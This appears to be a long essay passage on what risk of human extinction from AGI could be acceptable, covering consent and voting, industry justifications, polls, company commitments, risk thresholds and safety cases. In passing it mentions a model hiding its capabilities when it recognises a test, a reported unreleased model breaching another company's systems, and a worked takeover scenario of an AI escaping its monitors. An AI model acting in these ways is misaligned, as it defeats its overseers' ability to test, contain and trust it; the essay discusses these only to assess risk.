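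Denkenberger asked on the forum whether a United Nations vote would make a 33% chance of doom acceptable. A General Assembly vote would be a poor substitute for asking people, because each country has one vote, so a majority of members can represent well under a tenth of humanity, and many governments don't answer to their citizens. In the Security Council, any of the five permanent members can block a decision alone. An honest worldwide referendum that goes in favour of AGI would be a fairer case to consider.

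Everyone who voted yes would have waived their own complaint about the risk, but everyone else would not have. If 60% of humanity voted yes, the other 40% would suffer about 33 million of the 82 million expected deaths at a 1% risk, and more than a billion expected deaths at a 33% risk. Even if 99% of people agreed to the 1% risk, the remaining 1% would account for 820,000 expected deaths.

Democracies often overrule minorities, on matters such as taxes and speed limits. The losers accept this partly because they may win the next vote, but after extinction there would be no next vote. Conscription is a closer comparison, since an elected government may force people who voted against a war to fight in it, and some of them will die. If this is ever justified, it is usually because losing the war would be terrible for the conscripts too.

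Children can't consent, but parents can accept a risk for a child's sake. A 1% risk of extinction reduces the life expectancy of a ten-year-old with 65 years left by about eight months. A parent might reasonably accept that in exchange for a cure for the diseases of old age. A 33% risk reduces the same child's life expectancy by 21 years, and to make up for that loss, AGI would have to add 32 years to the life of a child who survived. Parents agree to operations that kill one child in three only when the child is likely to die without surgery.

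People who have not been born can't vote either, and the living are badly placed to vote for them. Suppose every living adult voted to accept a 33% risk of extinction because they expected AGI to give them centuries of life. They would be risking the whole human future for their own benefit. Anyone who takes an impersonal view will count the loss of that future as enormous, and no living voter can waive it.

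A 33% risk of human extinction would sometimes be acceptable. Suppose an asteroid had a 50% chance of killing everyone, and the only way to deflect it had a 33% chance of killing everyone. The attempt would raise everyone's chance of survival from 50% to 67%, including that of people who voted against it. A majority would surely be entitled to approve it, and in an emergency a government might be right to act without waiting for a vote.

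AGI would be like this only if the world without it were about as dangerous. If AGI mainly offered wealth or a longer life, a 33% risk might still appeal to a dying patient or to someone who badly wanted to live for a thousand years. It would be a terrible bet for a healthy teenager who wanted neither. If a majority voted to take the risk, they would be endangering the teenager for something they wanted, and the vote would not make that fair.

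A vote could do much more to justify a 1% risk. AGI would need to add only about five months to the average remaining life to offset that risk, so it could plausibly leave almost every dissenter better off by their own standards, as long as everyone shared the benefits. Denkenberger's example therefore shows that authority isn't enough to justify a gamble, but it doesn't show that authority is unnecessary.

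A vote against AGI would bind a minority too. Patients with incurable diseases might accept a 1% risk, and they could fairly say that healthy people had voted to let them die. Failing to save people is less serious than killing them, which weakens this complaint but doesn't remove it. A ban with no end date therefore also requires some authority to impose it, although a temporary ban would constrain later voters less.

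### "Somebody else will build it"

AI companies have not held a referendum on the risk, and their employees often defend the work by saying that others will build AGI anyway. Those who make this argument most candidly concede that cures and economic growth do not justify the present risk, that no private company should be able to impose such a risk on everyone, and that a wiser world would not yet let anybody build superintelligence. Their remaining reason for doing the work is the fear that somebody less careful will build it first.

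In a July 2025 interview with Wiblin, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic, rated humanity's handling of AI close to zero on a scale of zero to ten. He rejected the idea that companies are trapped in a race they would all like to stop, arguing that many developers do not believe in the danger or do not mind it, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He expected that if everyone who shared his fears left the industry, progress would slow only slightly. He would welcome the slowdown, but thought the loss of careful people would make things worse overall.

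Karnofsky has a large financial stake in this being true, since his wife is Anthropic's president. That doesn't make him wrong, and he explained how taking part could help. A leading company can develop cheap safety measures for others to copy, try out policies that regulators might later require, and show the world what advanced AI can do. He compared this with campaigns that persuaded companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens, which improved many animals' lives without ending factory farming. But he also said that only government policy could reduce the risk from AI to a low level.

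He also makes a moral argument. Littering is wrong, he says, partly because the world would be better if everyone who thinks as you do stopped, but that reasoning fails when the other people don't think as you do. Someone who fights back when surrounded by tigers has not broken an agreement with them. This comparison leaves out bystanders, however. Unlike a person fighting tigers, a company racing against reckless rivals endangers billions of people who are not in the race.

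The defence depends on whether taking part raises or lowers the total risk. Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of killing everyone if a careful company stays out. If the company's safety work lowers that to 9%, joining prevents 82 million expected deaths. If competition from the company makes rivals hurry and raises the risk to 11%, joining adds 82 million. Experts disagree so widely about the risk that nobody can measure a change of one percentage point, so the company has to rely on its own judgement of whether its influence is good.

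The unilateralist's curse applies to that judgement too. Suppose that joining the race does more harm than good, and that five groups of well-meaning founders each independently have a 20% chance of believing otherwise. Then there is a 67% chance that at least one group starts a company. People who decided that joining would be harmful don't run AI laboratories, so it isn't reassuring that the people who do run them think they are helping.

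Judging rivals is also hard. In 1939 the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that uranium might make an enormously powerful explosion possible, and at first he vowed to tell nobody. When war broke out, he feared that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which, according to Bostrom et al., triggered the British project. He later left the Manhattan Project after concluding that he had overestimated the German threat and underestimated the chance that America would use the bomb offensively. His fear was reasonable and his motives were good, but he helped start work on a real weapon in response to a rival that was much further behind than he had thought.

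The defence that somebody else would do it anyway can excuse some people and not others. A contract killer who takes a job for that reason is still a murderer, even if he is right. A man who takes the job to warn the victim has done nothing wrong. An AI company that claims to be more like the second man should be able to point to dangers that its existence has reduced. It should also want the race to end, which means supporting rules that would bind it along with everyone else and being willing to stop if its rivals did. Its own work may become the main danger, and then it should stop even if they don't.

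If a company meets none of these conditions, "somebody else will build it" explains its behaviour but does not justify it. The claim describes real pressure on the company, but it becomes less true with each company that stops making it, because the companies making it are referring to one another.

A safety researcher can be right to work at a company that should not have been founded, because the work may reduce the danger the company poses. But employees who own shares will lose money if the company slows down, and people are bad at noticing when a financial interest affects their judgement. Giving up the shares, or promising most of them to charity, would make their reasoning easier for outsiders to trust.

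### Do the people building AI want what everyone else wants?

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, claims that many people in AI companies are utilitarians, who want to maximise the total wellbeing of all sentient beings. If AIs could be far happier and far more numerous than people, a strict utilitarian might give them the universe's resources and accept a risk of human extinction, a trade-off most of the public would reject.

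This is a fair account of what a strict version of the theory could recommend, but there is little evidence that people in AI companies would act on it. The essay's only figures are guesses by Andrew Critch, a researcher at Berkeley. He estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with human extinction because AI would be morally superior, and another 5% because AI would be fitter to survive. The essay cites no survey for either number. Much of its other evidence about the companies concerns who lived with or married whom, which is a poor guide to what anyone would do with a superintelligence.

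Several of the most alarming quotations come from people outside the leading laboratories. The computer scientist Rich Sutton said human extinction would be "OK" if people were really holding the universe back. Tom Davidson, a researcher at a think tank, wrote that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, but he was comparing AI with a single human ruler, not with democracy. The essay concedes that perhaps none of the influential employees it names would endorse extinction. It also describes a paper by Bostrom and Carl Shulman that considers giving 99.99% of resources to extremely happy AIs and 0.01% to humans, who would survive under that arrangement.

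Utilitarianism can also make people more cautious, because it counts the future lives that extinction would prevent. It favours recklessness mainly when utilitarians expect happy AIs to replace the people who died. The essay doesn't establish how many AI developers expect that.

A weaker version of the charge is more convincing. A small group's unusual values can distort a decision about risk even if nobody wants extinction. A developer who cares intensely about scientific discovery, or about the happiness of future machines, will see larger benefits in AGI than most people do and will accept more danger to get them. The essay's own proposals have the same weakness, though. It suggests teaching AIs "Eigenism", a theory that people should care most about those they are most closely connected with. This theory may be closer to common sense than such a developer's values, but the public hasn't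 voted for either.

### What people say when someone asks them

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a poll of 2,000 American adults taken that autumn. It appears on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns for limits on AI. Respondents answered separate questions about "expert-level" AI, which is close to AGI as defined here, and "superhuman" AI, which is close to superintelligence.

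| View of how development should proceed | Expert-level AI | Superhuman AI |
|---|---|---|
| Never, or only after confirming that it is safe and controllable | 56% | 64% |
| Ambiguous | 22% | 16% |
| Through normal business processes, or as quickly as possible | 17% | 16% |

(The pollsters' summary puts support for developing expert-level AI at just under one in ten, which contradicts the 17% in their detailed results.)

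Respondents clearly rejected the current approach, but only 30% said that nobody should ever develop superhuman AI. About another 34% would allow it once somebody had confirmed that it was safe, though the pollsters didn't ask how certain that confirmation would have to be. Respondents also saw benefits, with 83% saying that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI and 58% saying the same of using superhuman AI to end disease, ageing and death.

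Some of the other answers are hard to interpret. About 23% called the potential extinction of humanity a *bad* reason not to develop superhuman AI. Perhaps they thought extinction unlikely, or perhaps the double negative confused them, since between 22% and 24% gave the same answer about every other danger on the list. People who worked in AI were the group most likely to support unrestricted development, at 52%, yet even more of them supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both.

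When the pollsters asked who should determine whether and how to develop advanced AI, international scientific organisations came first, followed by government regulators, independent scientific organisations and, in fourth place, the companies building it. A scientific body could estimate the risk better than a referendum could, but someone would still have to authorise it to accept the risk on other people's behalf. American adults, who make up about 3% of humanity, can't do that on their own.

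### Calls and agreements so far

The Statement on Superintelligence, published in October 2025, does include the public. Its signatories, including several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The second condition separates the authority to accept the risk from safety, as this problem requires, but it doesn't specify how much support is enough, or whose. If the American poll is any guide, support is at 16%, far too low to meet the condition. The ban also wouldn't cover an AGI that falls short of superintelligence, even if it carried a 1% risk of extinction.

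In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They warned that AI might soon automate AI research and improve faster than people could understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately slowing progress, so that the world would have the option, but they did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

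The letter also complicates Karnofsky's argument. Its signatories say each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, but Karnofsky had said that this kind of trap did not explain the race. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories all endorsed a slower pace within nine hours on 12 September 2026, the day Dario Amodei published an essay calling for one. They now said they would put safety ahead of growth, even if that required sacrifices. Some of them may have been saying what the public wanted to hear, and the four are not the whole industry. Still, their endorsements made it harder for any of them to claim that the others would never agree to slow down.

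Governments have done little to decide who may accept this risk. The White House accord that leading companies signed that month is voluntary. The United States and China have agreed to a dialogue about AI, but it commits neither country to a limit.

On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. According to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*, Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a frontier model before using it for research that makes later models more capable. By the earlier comparison with ordinary deaths, a six-week delay saves lives on balance if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than about 0.09 percentage points. That threshold is low for a delay spent on safety, but Anthropic hasn't published an estimate of how much the delay will lower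 the risk.

Amodei doesn't think such gestures are enough. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports his argument that only legislation can make every company comply. He wants companies to assess the risks before each new training run as well as before each release, and he would let a regulator ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous. Eleven days earlier, Anthropic had raised $81.3 billion by selling shares to the public, and its new shareholders had paid for the prospect of rapid growth. A law that applied to every competitor would protect the company from some of the pressure from these shareholders to grow quickly.

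The same day, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limiting how far superintelligence may exceed human abilities and requiring developers to prove that their safeguards are adequate before crossing each threshold. OpenAI said that its own pause in September had put it at a real competitive disadvantage, and that it often makes safety decisions without knowing what standards other laboratories follow. It wrote that it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control of the future. This commitment addresses disempowerment more directly than extinction, and it doesn't specify what probability would be too high.

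OpenAI also wrote that "society must answer" the question of how far superintelligence should surpass people. It didn't suggest how, and earlier in the same essay it had called it imperative to keep building smarter AI. Amodei at least names a body that could say no, but his proposal is for American law. Bostrom and colleagues warn that when countries defer only to their own laws, the unilateralist's curse reappears between governments, and the country with the most optimistic regulator decides for the rest.

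## Setting a limit and checking that it is met

A regulator with the power to block AGI would still need to know how much risk is too much. Several people have suggested a limit. The forum's median was 1%, and Aaronson said 2%. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed 0.001% per century. Other figures come from the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the physicists Compton and Kent. The expected deaths in the table are for the period stated with each limit and assume that the limit refers to extinction.

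| Source | Limit | Period | Basis | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aaronson | 2% | One-time | Answers to humanity's greatest questions | 164 million |
| Forum median | 1% | One-time | Each voter's own reasons | 82 million |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | 0.001% | A century | Researchers' proposal | 82,000 |
| Compton, reportedly | 3 in a million | One bomb test | Wartime need | 25,000 |
| Stuart Russell | 1 in 100 million | A year | Stricter than for a nuclear meltdown | 82 |
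| Kent | 10⁻¹⁵ | A year | British radiation rule, scaled to everyone alive | 0.000008 |

Anyone who shares Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% doesn't have to choose between these limits, because the risk would exceed all of them. The choice matters more to people with low estimates. A 0.01% risk would meet the first two limits but not the other four. A 1% risk would be below Aaronson's limit, equal to the forum's, and above the rest.

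*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don’t understand the risks* (2025) quotes Russell, who takes one in ten million a year as an acceptable chance of a nuclear meltdown and concludes that an acceptable chance of extinction must be between one in 100 million and one in a billion. His limit for extinction is therefore only ten to a hundred times stricter than the one for a meltdown, even though extinction would kill eight million times as many people as a meltdown that killed a thousand.

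Russell adds that today's AI systems are 100,000 to a million times too dangerous. Those multiples imply a risk of about 0.1% a year, or roughly 10% over a century. Hubinger estimates a 10% risk over a single decade, which would make Russell's multiples about ten times too low.

In testimony quoted in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, Russell said the human race would accept a risk of roughly one in 100 million a year as reasonable. That is a claim about public opinion, and a survey could test it.

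### Asking people what they would tolerate

Surveys usually ask people how likely extinction is, not how high a risk of it they would accept. *Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) asked members of the public to rate on a slider how likely AI was to cause human extinction "in the next decade or two". A separate question asked whether AI progress should speed up, continue at its current rate, slow down or pause indefinitely.

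Together, such answers give a rough idea of each person's limit. Someone who puts the risk at 5% and wants progress to continue at its current rate seems willing to tolerate that risk. Someone who gives the same estimate but wants an indefinite pause seems unwilling to, although that person may be more worried about jobs. But the slider moved in steps of one percentage point, so it could not record any of the four strictest limits in the table. It also started at zero, so a respondent who left it alone would look the same as one who was certain that AI is safe.

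The Future of Life Institute's *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI* reports that two thirds of adults saw at least a 61% chance of "significant harm to humanity" from advanced AI without proper safeguards. This is even weaker evidence about a limit on extinction risk, since "significant harm" could mean mass unemployment.

An informal web page, *Should we build ASI*, has a better question. Visitors vote on whether to build a superintelligence with a 90% chance of curing every disease, letting people live as long as they want and making everyone richer than today's richest person. It also has a 10% chance of causing human extinction, which amounts to 820 million expected deaths. Visitors who vote yes would accept at least a 10% risk for those benefits, while those who vote no have a lower limit. The page's visitors don't represent the public, but a pollster could ask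 a representative sample the same question.

The pollster could also ask some respondents about a 10% risk of extinction, others about 1% and the rest about 0.01%, and see which of these risks a majority would accept. If support were the same at 1% and 0.01%, the respondents would probably be reacting to the word "extinction" rather than the number. Repeating the survey with smaller benefits, such as a cure for one disease, would show whether people have a single limit or one that depends on the benefit.

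### Borrowing a limit from another industry

An industry's risk limit reflects what people get in return for the risk. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) compares the warnings about AI to Boeing's head of safety announcing a one in ten chance that the next generation of aircraft ends in catastrophe, and argues that almost nobody would tolerate that from a plane, a drug or a reactor. This is true of planes and reactors, but patients with some cancers accept treatments about that dangerous because the alternative is worse.

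*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gave the first detailed account of how a risk limit might work for AI. It found that regulators in other industries choose limits in three main ways. Some base them on the risks people already accept, others copy another industry's limits, and a few compare costs and benefits.

The first method would set a fairly lenient limit for AGI. People accept road traffic, which carries about the same lifetime risk as the 1% case. But James Hammitt, a risk analyst at Harvard, told Broad and Metz in *AI could possibly end humanity* that people tolerate familiar risks and fear new ones. They drive more often than they fly, so they wrongly think flying is more dangerous. Because people accept risks partly out of habit, a limit based on driving might be too loose for AGI, and one based on the public's fear of new technology might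 be too strict.

A regulator that copies another industry's limit gets very different answers depending on what it copies. The table starts with the level at which Koessler and colleagues report that existing rules make a risk unacceptable. The middle column applies the same probability to extinction, and the last column reduces it in proportion to the number of deaths.

| Existing limit | Same probability for extinction | Reduced in proportion to deaths |
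|---|---|---|
| British nuclear plants: 1 in 10,000 a year that a member of the public dies | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁴ a year |
| British transport of dangerous substances: 1 in 10,000 a year for 1,000 deaths | 1 in 10,000 a year | 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹ a year |
| Swiss tunnels and fixed installations: 1 in a billion a year for 1,000 deaths | 1 in a billion a year | 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁶ a year |
| American aircraft: 1 in a billion per flight-hour for a failure that prevents a safe landing | 1 in 114,000 a year | 2.1 × 10⁻¹³ a year |

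(The aircraft row assumes a year of continuous flight with 200 people on board.)

The 1% case is more than 800 million times even the loosest limit in the last column. Scaling a limit this way keeps the expected deaths from each project the same, so a technology that endangers everyone is allowed no more expected deaths than one tunnel. Like Kent's comparison with a waste site, this scaling ignores the benefits. If AGI benefited everyone as much as a power station benefits its neighbours, it would be fairer to compare the risk to each person, as the middle column does.

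By that standard, a one-time 1% risk equals a hundred years at the highest risk that British rules allow a nuclear plant to impose on a member of the public. Under the same rules, a risk below one in a million a year counts as "broadly acceptable", a threshold many regulators in other industries also use. Ten thousand years at that rate would add up to 1%. The middle column may be too lenient, though, because it leaves out future generations.

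The Swiss and British limits for an accident that kills a thousand people also differ by a factor of 100,000. These rules cover different facilities, but a gap that large suggests they don't reflect a shared view about how much a thousand deaths matter. A developer free to choose which industry to copy could arrive at almost any limit.

Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to weigh AI's harms against its benefits directly, because no other industry offers comparable benefits. The maritime industry did something similar when it used airlines' revenue to estimate how much benefit should justify one death, then applied that ratio to ships. Revenue would be a poor measure for AI, since a company might earn little from a scientific discovery that saved millions of people. The earlier comparisons with ageing and economic growth were attempts to count such benefits, and produced limits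 ranging from below 1% to 97%.

Many industries set two limits on risk. Above the higher limit, the risk is unacceptable whatever it would cost to reduce. Between the two, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of going further would be "grossly disproportionate" to the benefit. Engineers call this rule ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable". Under a single limit of 1%, by contrast, a developer at 0.9% would have no reason to reduce the risk further.

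ALARP is harder to justify when caution leads to deaths as well as financial costs. If AGI would end all ordinary deaths, cutting the risk from 1% to 0.9% justifies a delay of up to 48 days, by the earlier calculation. If "grossly disproportionate" meant three times the benefit, a developer would have to accept a delay of up to 144 days, and a delay that long would lead to three times as many deaths as it prevented. A regulator could defend this only by treating extinction as worse than the same number of separate deaths, which is a reasonable view, but the regulator should state it openly.

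### What a limit has to cover

*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, from If Anyone Builds It, reproduces two probabilities that Paul Christiano gave in 2023, neither of which is a probability of extinction. He put the chance that most humans die within ten years of building powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future by then at 46%. The project would meet a 30% limit on the first estimate but not on the second.

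A limit also has to specify how long people must wait before concluding that nothing has gone wrong. Koessler and colleagues suggest that twelve months would fit the business cycle, but note that someone using AI to develop a biological weapon might need several years. An AI takeover could take much longer to cause extinction, and Greenblatt's estimate, mentioned earlier, allows 300 years for it. A limit on deaths in the first year would miss nearly all of that danger.

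Setting a separate limit for each category of danger can raise the total risk allowed without anyone noticing. Stuart Russell, in Gulf News' *AI researchers warn superintelligence could threaten humanity*, imagines a future AI spreading new pathogens, persuading people to start a nuclear war, or removing oxygen from the atmosphere. If each of these had a 1% limit, the total could reach almost 3%. American rocket launches once had separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic gas and blast. When regulators replaced these with a combined limit, they set it at 100 in a million, which kept the total about the same.

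Somebody also has to decide which deaths count as caused by AGI. Koessler and colleagues suggest counting harm that comes directly from developing, deploying or using an AI system, including harm caused by criminals, but not harm to workers who lose their jobs. By that definition, a pandemic started by a terrorist would count if AGI helped design the virus. A war between countries racing to build AGI would be harder to classify, because it might start before anyone had built AGI.

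*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that many developers measure only the risk that a system adds to a baseline, such as the company's last model, a competitor's model or what people could do without AI. Ziosi and colleagues warn that risk can then build up unnoticed through a series of small increases. Suppose the first model carries a 0.1% risk of extinction and each new one is 0.1 percentage points more dangerous than the last. Each new model would pass a rule that allowed an increase of 0.2 points over the previous one. But the tenth would carry a 1% risk, and the ten together would carry about 5.4%.

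### Using the same limit more than once

Häggström warns against applying Aaronson's 2% separately to each new model. If a company may take that risk with one release, it may presumably take it with the next, and so may its competitors. The chance of surviving *n* releases is then 0.98ⁿ, which falls below one half after 35 releases. A risk of 1% a year makes extinction more likely than not within 69 years.

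If the total may not exceed 1%, each of *n* equally risky releases may carry a risk of at most 1 − 0.99^(1/*n*).

| Releases sharing a 1% total | Highest risk for each | Expected deaths for each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 8.2 million |
| 35 | 0.029% | 2.4 million |
| 100 | 0.01% | 820,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.001% | 82,000 |

Someone would also have to divide this allowance among companies. If five companies each used the whole 1%, the total risk would be 4.9%.

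These calculations use the risk of each release given that people have survived the earlier ones, and that risk could fall with experience. Suppose the only danger is a flaw that has a 2% chance of existing, would be shared by every model, and would kill everyone at the first release. Then 35 releases would carry the same 2% risk as one, because surviving the first would show that the flaw did not exist. But if the flaw became dangerous only in more capable models, surviving the early releases would be very weak evidence that later ones were safe.

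*On extinction risk over time and AI*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, draws a much stronger conclusion from the way risks add up. It argues that people who accept one risk of extinction for a good reason will accept another when given another good reason, until humanity is almost certainly extinct. Putting off the decision to stop has the same result, so the essay concludes that people should stop now. It compares this to playing Russian roulette a hundred times for a million dollars a round. With one bullet in six chambers, the player's chance of surviving all hundred rounds is about one in 80 million.

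The conclusion doesn't follow from the arithmetic. A series of risks can go on forever and still have a small total, as long as each is sufficiently smaller than the last. If the first release carried a 0.5% risk, the second 0.25%, and so on, the total would never exceed 1%. But the tenth release would have to stay below about 0.001%, even though its model would probably be far more powerful than the first. A commenter on the essay pointed out that successful AGI might make further risks unnecessary by keeping people safe from then on. The essay makes exceptions for AI that lowers the overall risk of extinction and for preventing something worse than extinction, such as a permanent global dictatorship.

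Counting only releases leaves out the risk from models still in the laboratory. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. A model capable of killing everyone might do so before its release, so training and testing also need a share of the allowance.

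### What companies and regulators use instead

AI companies mostly define limits by what a model can do. For instance, a company might require certain safeguards before it releases a model that can seriously help someone make a biological weapon. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which rated models from low to critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. A model's overall rating was its highest rating in any area.

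Such capability thresholds are popular because companies can test for a capability more easily than they can estimate a probability. Koessler and colleagues think companies should rely mainly on capability thresholds for now, but should derive them from a limit on risk. A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, then work out how a model could cause the harm and which capabilities would push the risk over the limit. Without the first step, a company may know that its model is below a threshold but not whether the threshold is safe.

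Few companies seem to have taken that first step. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "deemed intolerable", but they could define those thresholds by capabilities alone. Two years later, Ziosi and colleagues found that capability thresholds were still the usual approach. They object that these thresholds show a model could cause harm but often don't account for how likely the harm is. Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, companies should explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. But they define their own risk levels, and the code doesn't set a maximum probability of extinction.

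Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a safety report published with the model in September 2026, rates the risk from misalignment as "low". Readers can't compare "low" with any of the limits above. If it meant a 0.01% chance of extinction, expected deaths would be 820,000, and if it meant 1%, they would be 82 million. A precise number might give a false impression of knowledge, but Anthropic could publish a range.

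Companies can also change the limits they set themselves. According to The Business Times' *If AI has a one-in-five chance of destroying us*, nine of the twelve leading companies had set thresholds for caution and then moved them as competition increased. Gulf News reports that Anthropic removed a pledge to halt development if it failed to control the risks, on the grounds that a pause would leave development to less careful rivals. The Free Press Journal reports that OpenAI is rewriting its Preparedness Framework as its models approach or cross the old thresholds, though it is also strengthening its monitoring and safeguards.

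One purpose of setting a limit in advance, as Koessler and colleagues explain, is to stop a company from seeing how large a risk is and then deciding that it is acceptable. A company that can revise its limit once a model is ready has lost that protection. There can be good reasons to revise a threshold that dates from 2023, but keeping the protection would at least require an outside body to approve the change.

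### Showing that the risk is low enough

The physicist Max Tegmark wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligence, which he calls the "Compton constant" after Arthur Compton. In News Sniffer's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence*, he says that it isn't enough for a company to feel good about its model. But losing control would not necessarily cause extinction, so a company would need to publish a separate probability for each.

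Other industries can partly check their estimates against experience. Someone would need to see 299 independent launches without a catastrophe to be 95% confident, from that record alone, that the risk per launch is below 1%. AGI may be launched only once, and a project with a 10% risk would still avoid catastrophe nine times out of ten.

A developer therefore has to rely on an argument. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI called for structured safety documentation before any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning could continue. It would like this documentation to develop into safety cases, which are detailed, evidence-based arguments that a system's risk is acceptable and are already used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI treats this as an aspiration because more capable models bring new kinds of complexity that make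 it hard to be as rigorous as those industries.

An argument for safety can itself be wrong. Toby Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg explored this problem in *Probing the Improbable* (2010), using the debate about particle colliders as an example. The total risk has two parts:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe | sound argument) × P(sound argument) + P(catastrophe | flawed argument) × P(flawed argument).

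Suppose a laboratory concludes in its safety case that the risk of extinction is one in a billion, but there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument contains a serious flaw. If the risk would be 1% given such a flaw, the total risk is about one in 100,000. That is ten thousand times the laboratory's estimate, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a mistake.

This makes some limits much easier to check than others. If a flawed argument would mean a 10% risk, a developer who wanted to stay below 1% could accept a 5% chance of a flaw, which would contribute 0.5% to the risk. To meet Stuart Russell's limit of one in 100 million, the chance of a flaw would have to be below one in ten million. No long technical argument about a new technology is that reliable. Adopting such a limit would in practice ban AGI until developers found several independent arguments for its safety.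 The collider physicists had one argument from theory and another from the Moon's survival under cosmic rays, but AGI developers have no comparable evidence from nature.

The evidence in an AI safety case usually comes from tests, which Häggström considers inadequate. No finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet, and users have discovered new capabilities many months after a model's release. A model that recognised a test could also hide its capabilities. To trust the results, testers would have to know already that the model wasn't deceiving them, which is one of the things the tests are supposed to establish. This is a serious problem for the most capable models. Tests can still reveal that a model is dangerous, even if passing them doesn't show that it is safe.

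Asking experts doesn't settle the matter either. Hussein Abbass, a computing professor quoted by Gulf News, calls percentage predictions of doom "absolutely unscientific". If he is right, they can't be used to show whether the risk from AGI is above or below a limit. Surveys may also miss some sceptics. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of a leading AI association, declined to take part in the 2023 survey of researchers because he thought many of its questions assumed a doomer's point of view.

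Even with the right experts, the result depends on the method used to combine their answers. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.01% and another at 50%. The ordinary average is about 25%, far above a limit of 1%. Another common method takes the geometric mean of the odds. The odds are about one to 10,000 and one to one, so their geometric mean is about one to 100. That is a probability of 0.99%, so the project passes. A regulator would have to choose the method before seeing the estimates, because afterwards both sides would know which one they preferred.

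Koessler and colleagues suggest dividing a risk into steps and asking different assessors about each, so that nobody can easily aim for a convenient total. For example, one assessor might estimate a 20% chance that an AGI would want to take over. Others might estimate a 30% chance that it would then escape its monitors, a 50% chance that it would succeed after escaping, and a 25% chance that it would kill everyone if it succeeded. Multiplying these gives a 0.75% risk of extinction, which is below a limit of 1%. If each true probability were a fifth higher than its estimate, the risk would be about 1.6%. The method makes it easier to see where people disagree, but it doesn't make the total precise.

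Regulators would also struggle to check a company's figures. The company knows most about what its model can do, while governments have intelligence about terrorists and weaknesses in national defences, and each may be reluctant to share what the other needs. Koessler and colleagues think regulators may have to produce their own estimates, because a limit gives companies a reason to report low ones.

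### Who has to prove it

When credible estimates of the risk fall on both sides of a limit, whether development goes ahead depends on who has the burden of proof. With a 1% limit and estimates from below 0.01% to 70%, AGI development would go ahead if opponents had to prove that the risk is above the limit, but would wait if developers had to prove that it is below. Changing the limit to 0.1% or 10% would not alter either result.

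Häggström would put the burden of proof on developers, and he points out that people have taken such risks without meeting it. Physicists tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945 while there was still some doubt about whether it could ignite the atmosphere. A report on the question, dated 1946, judged this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". OpenAI released GPT-4 in 2023 although its technical report said only that the model was probably not yet able to copy itself and gather resources on its own, and that the risks needed further research. By Häggström's standard both decisions were wrong, even though they turned out well.

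Asking developers for proof of safety also makes sense, at least for a while, because wrongly launching a system could do more harm than wrongly delaying it. Suppose a system is either safe or carries a 10% risk of extinction, and a year's work would reveal which and fix any problem. At most, waiting would fail to prevent the 62 million deaths that ordinary causes bring about in a year. Launching an unsafe system would cause 820 million expected deaths. Waiting is therefore better if there is more than about an 8% chance that the system is unsafe.

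If the year's work revealed nothing, however, the delay would have caused those deaths without making AGI safer, and the regulator would face the same choice again. A developer who has to prove that AGI is safe can reasonably ask beforehand what evidence would be enough. Aircraft manufacturers know the standard for catastrophic failures before they build a plane. Before a company starts training, an AI regulator could likewise publish the limit, the dangers it covers, the required tests and the method for combining conflicting estimates. If no evidence would satisfy the regulator, it should say that it is imposing a ban.
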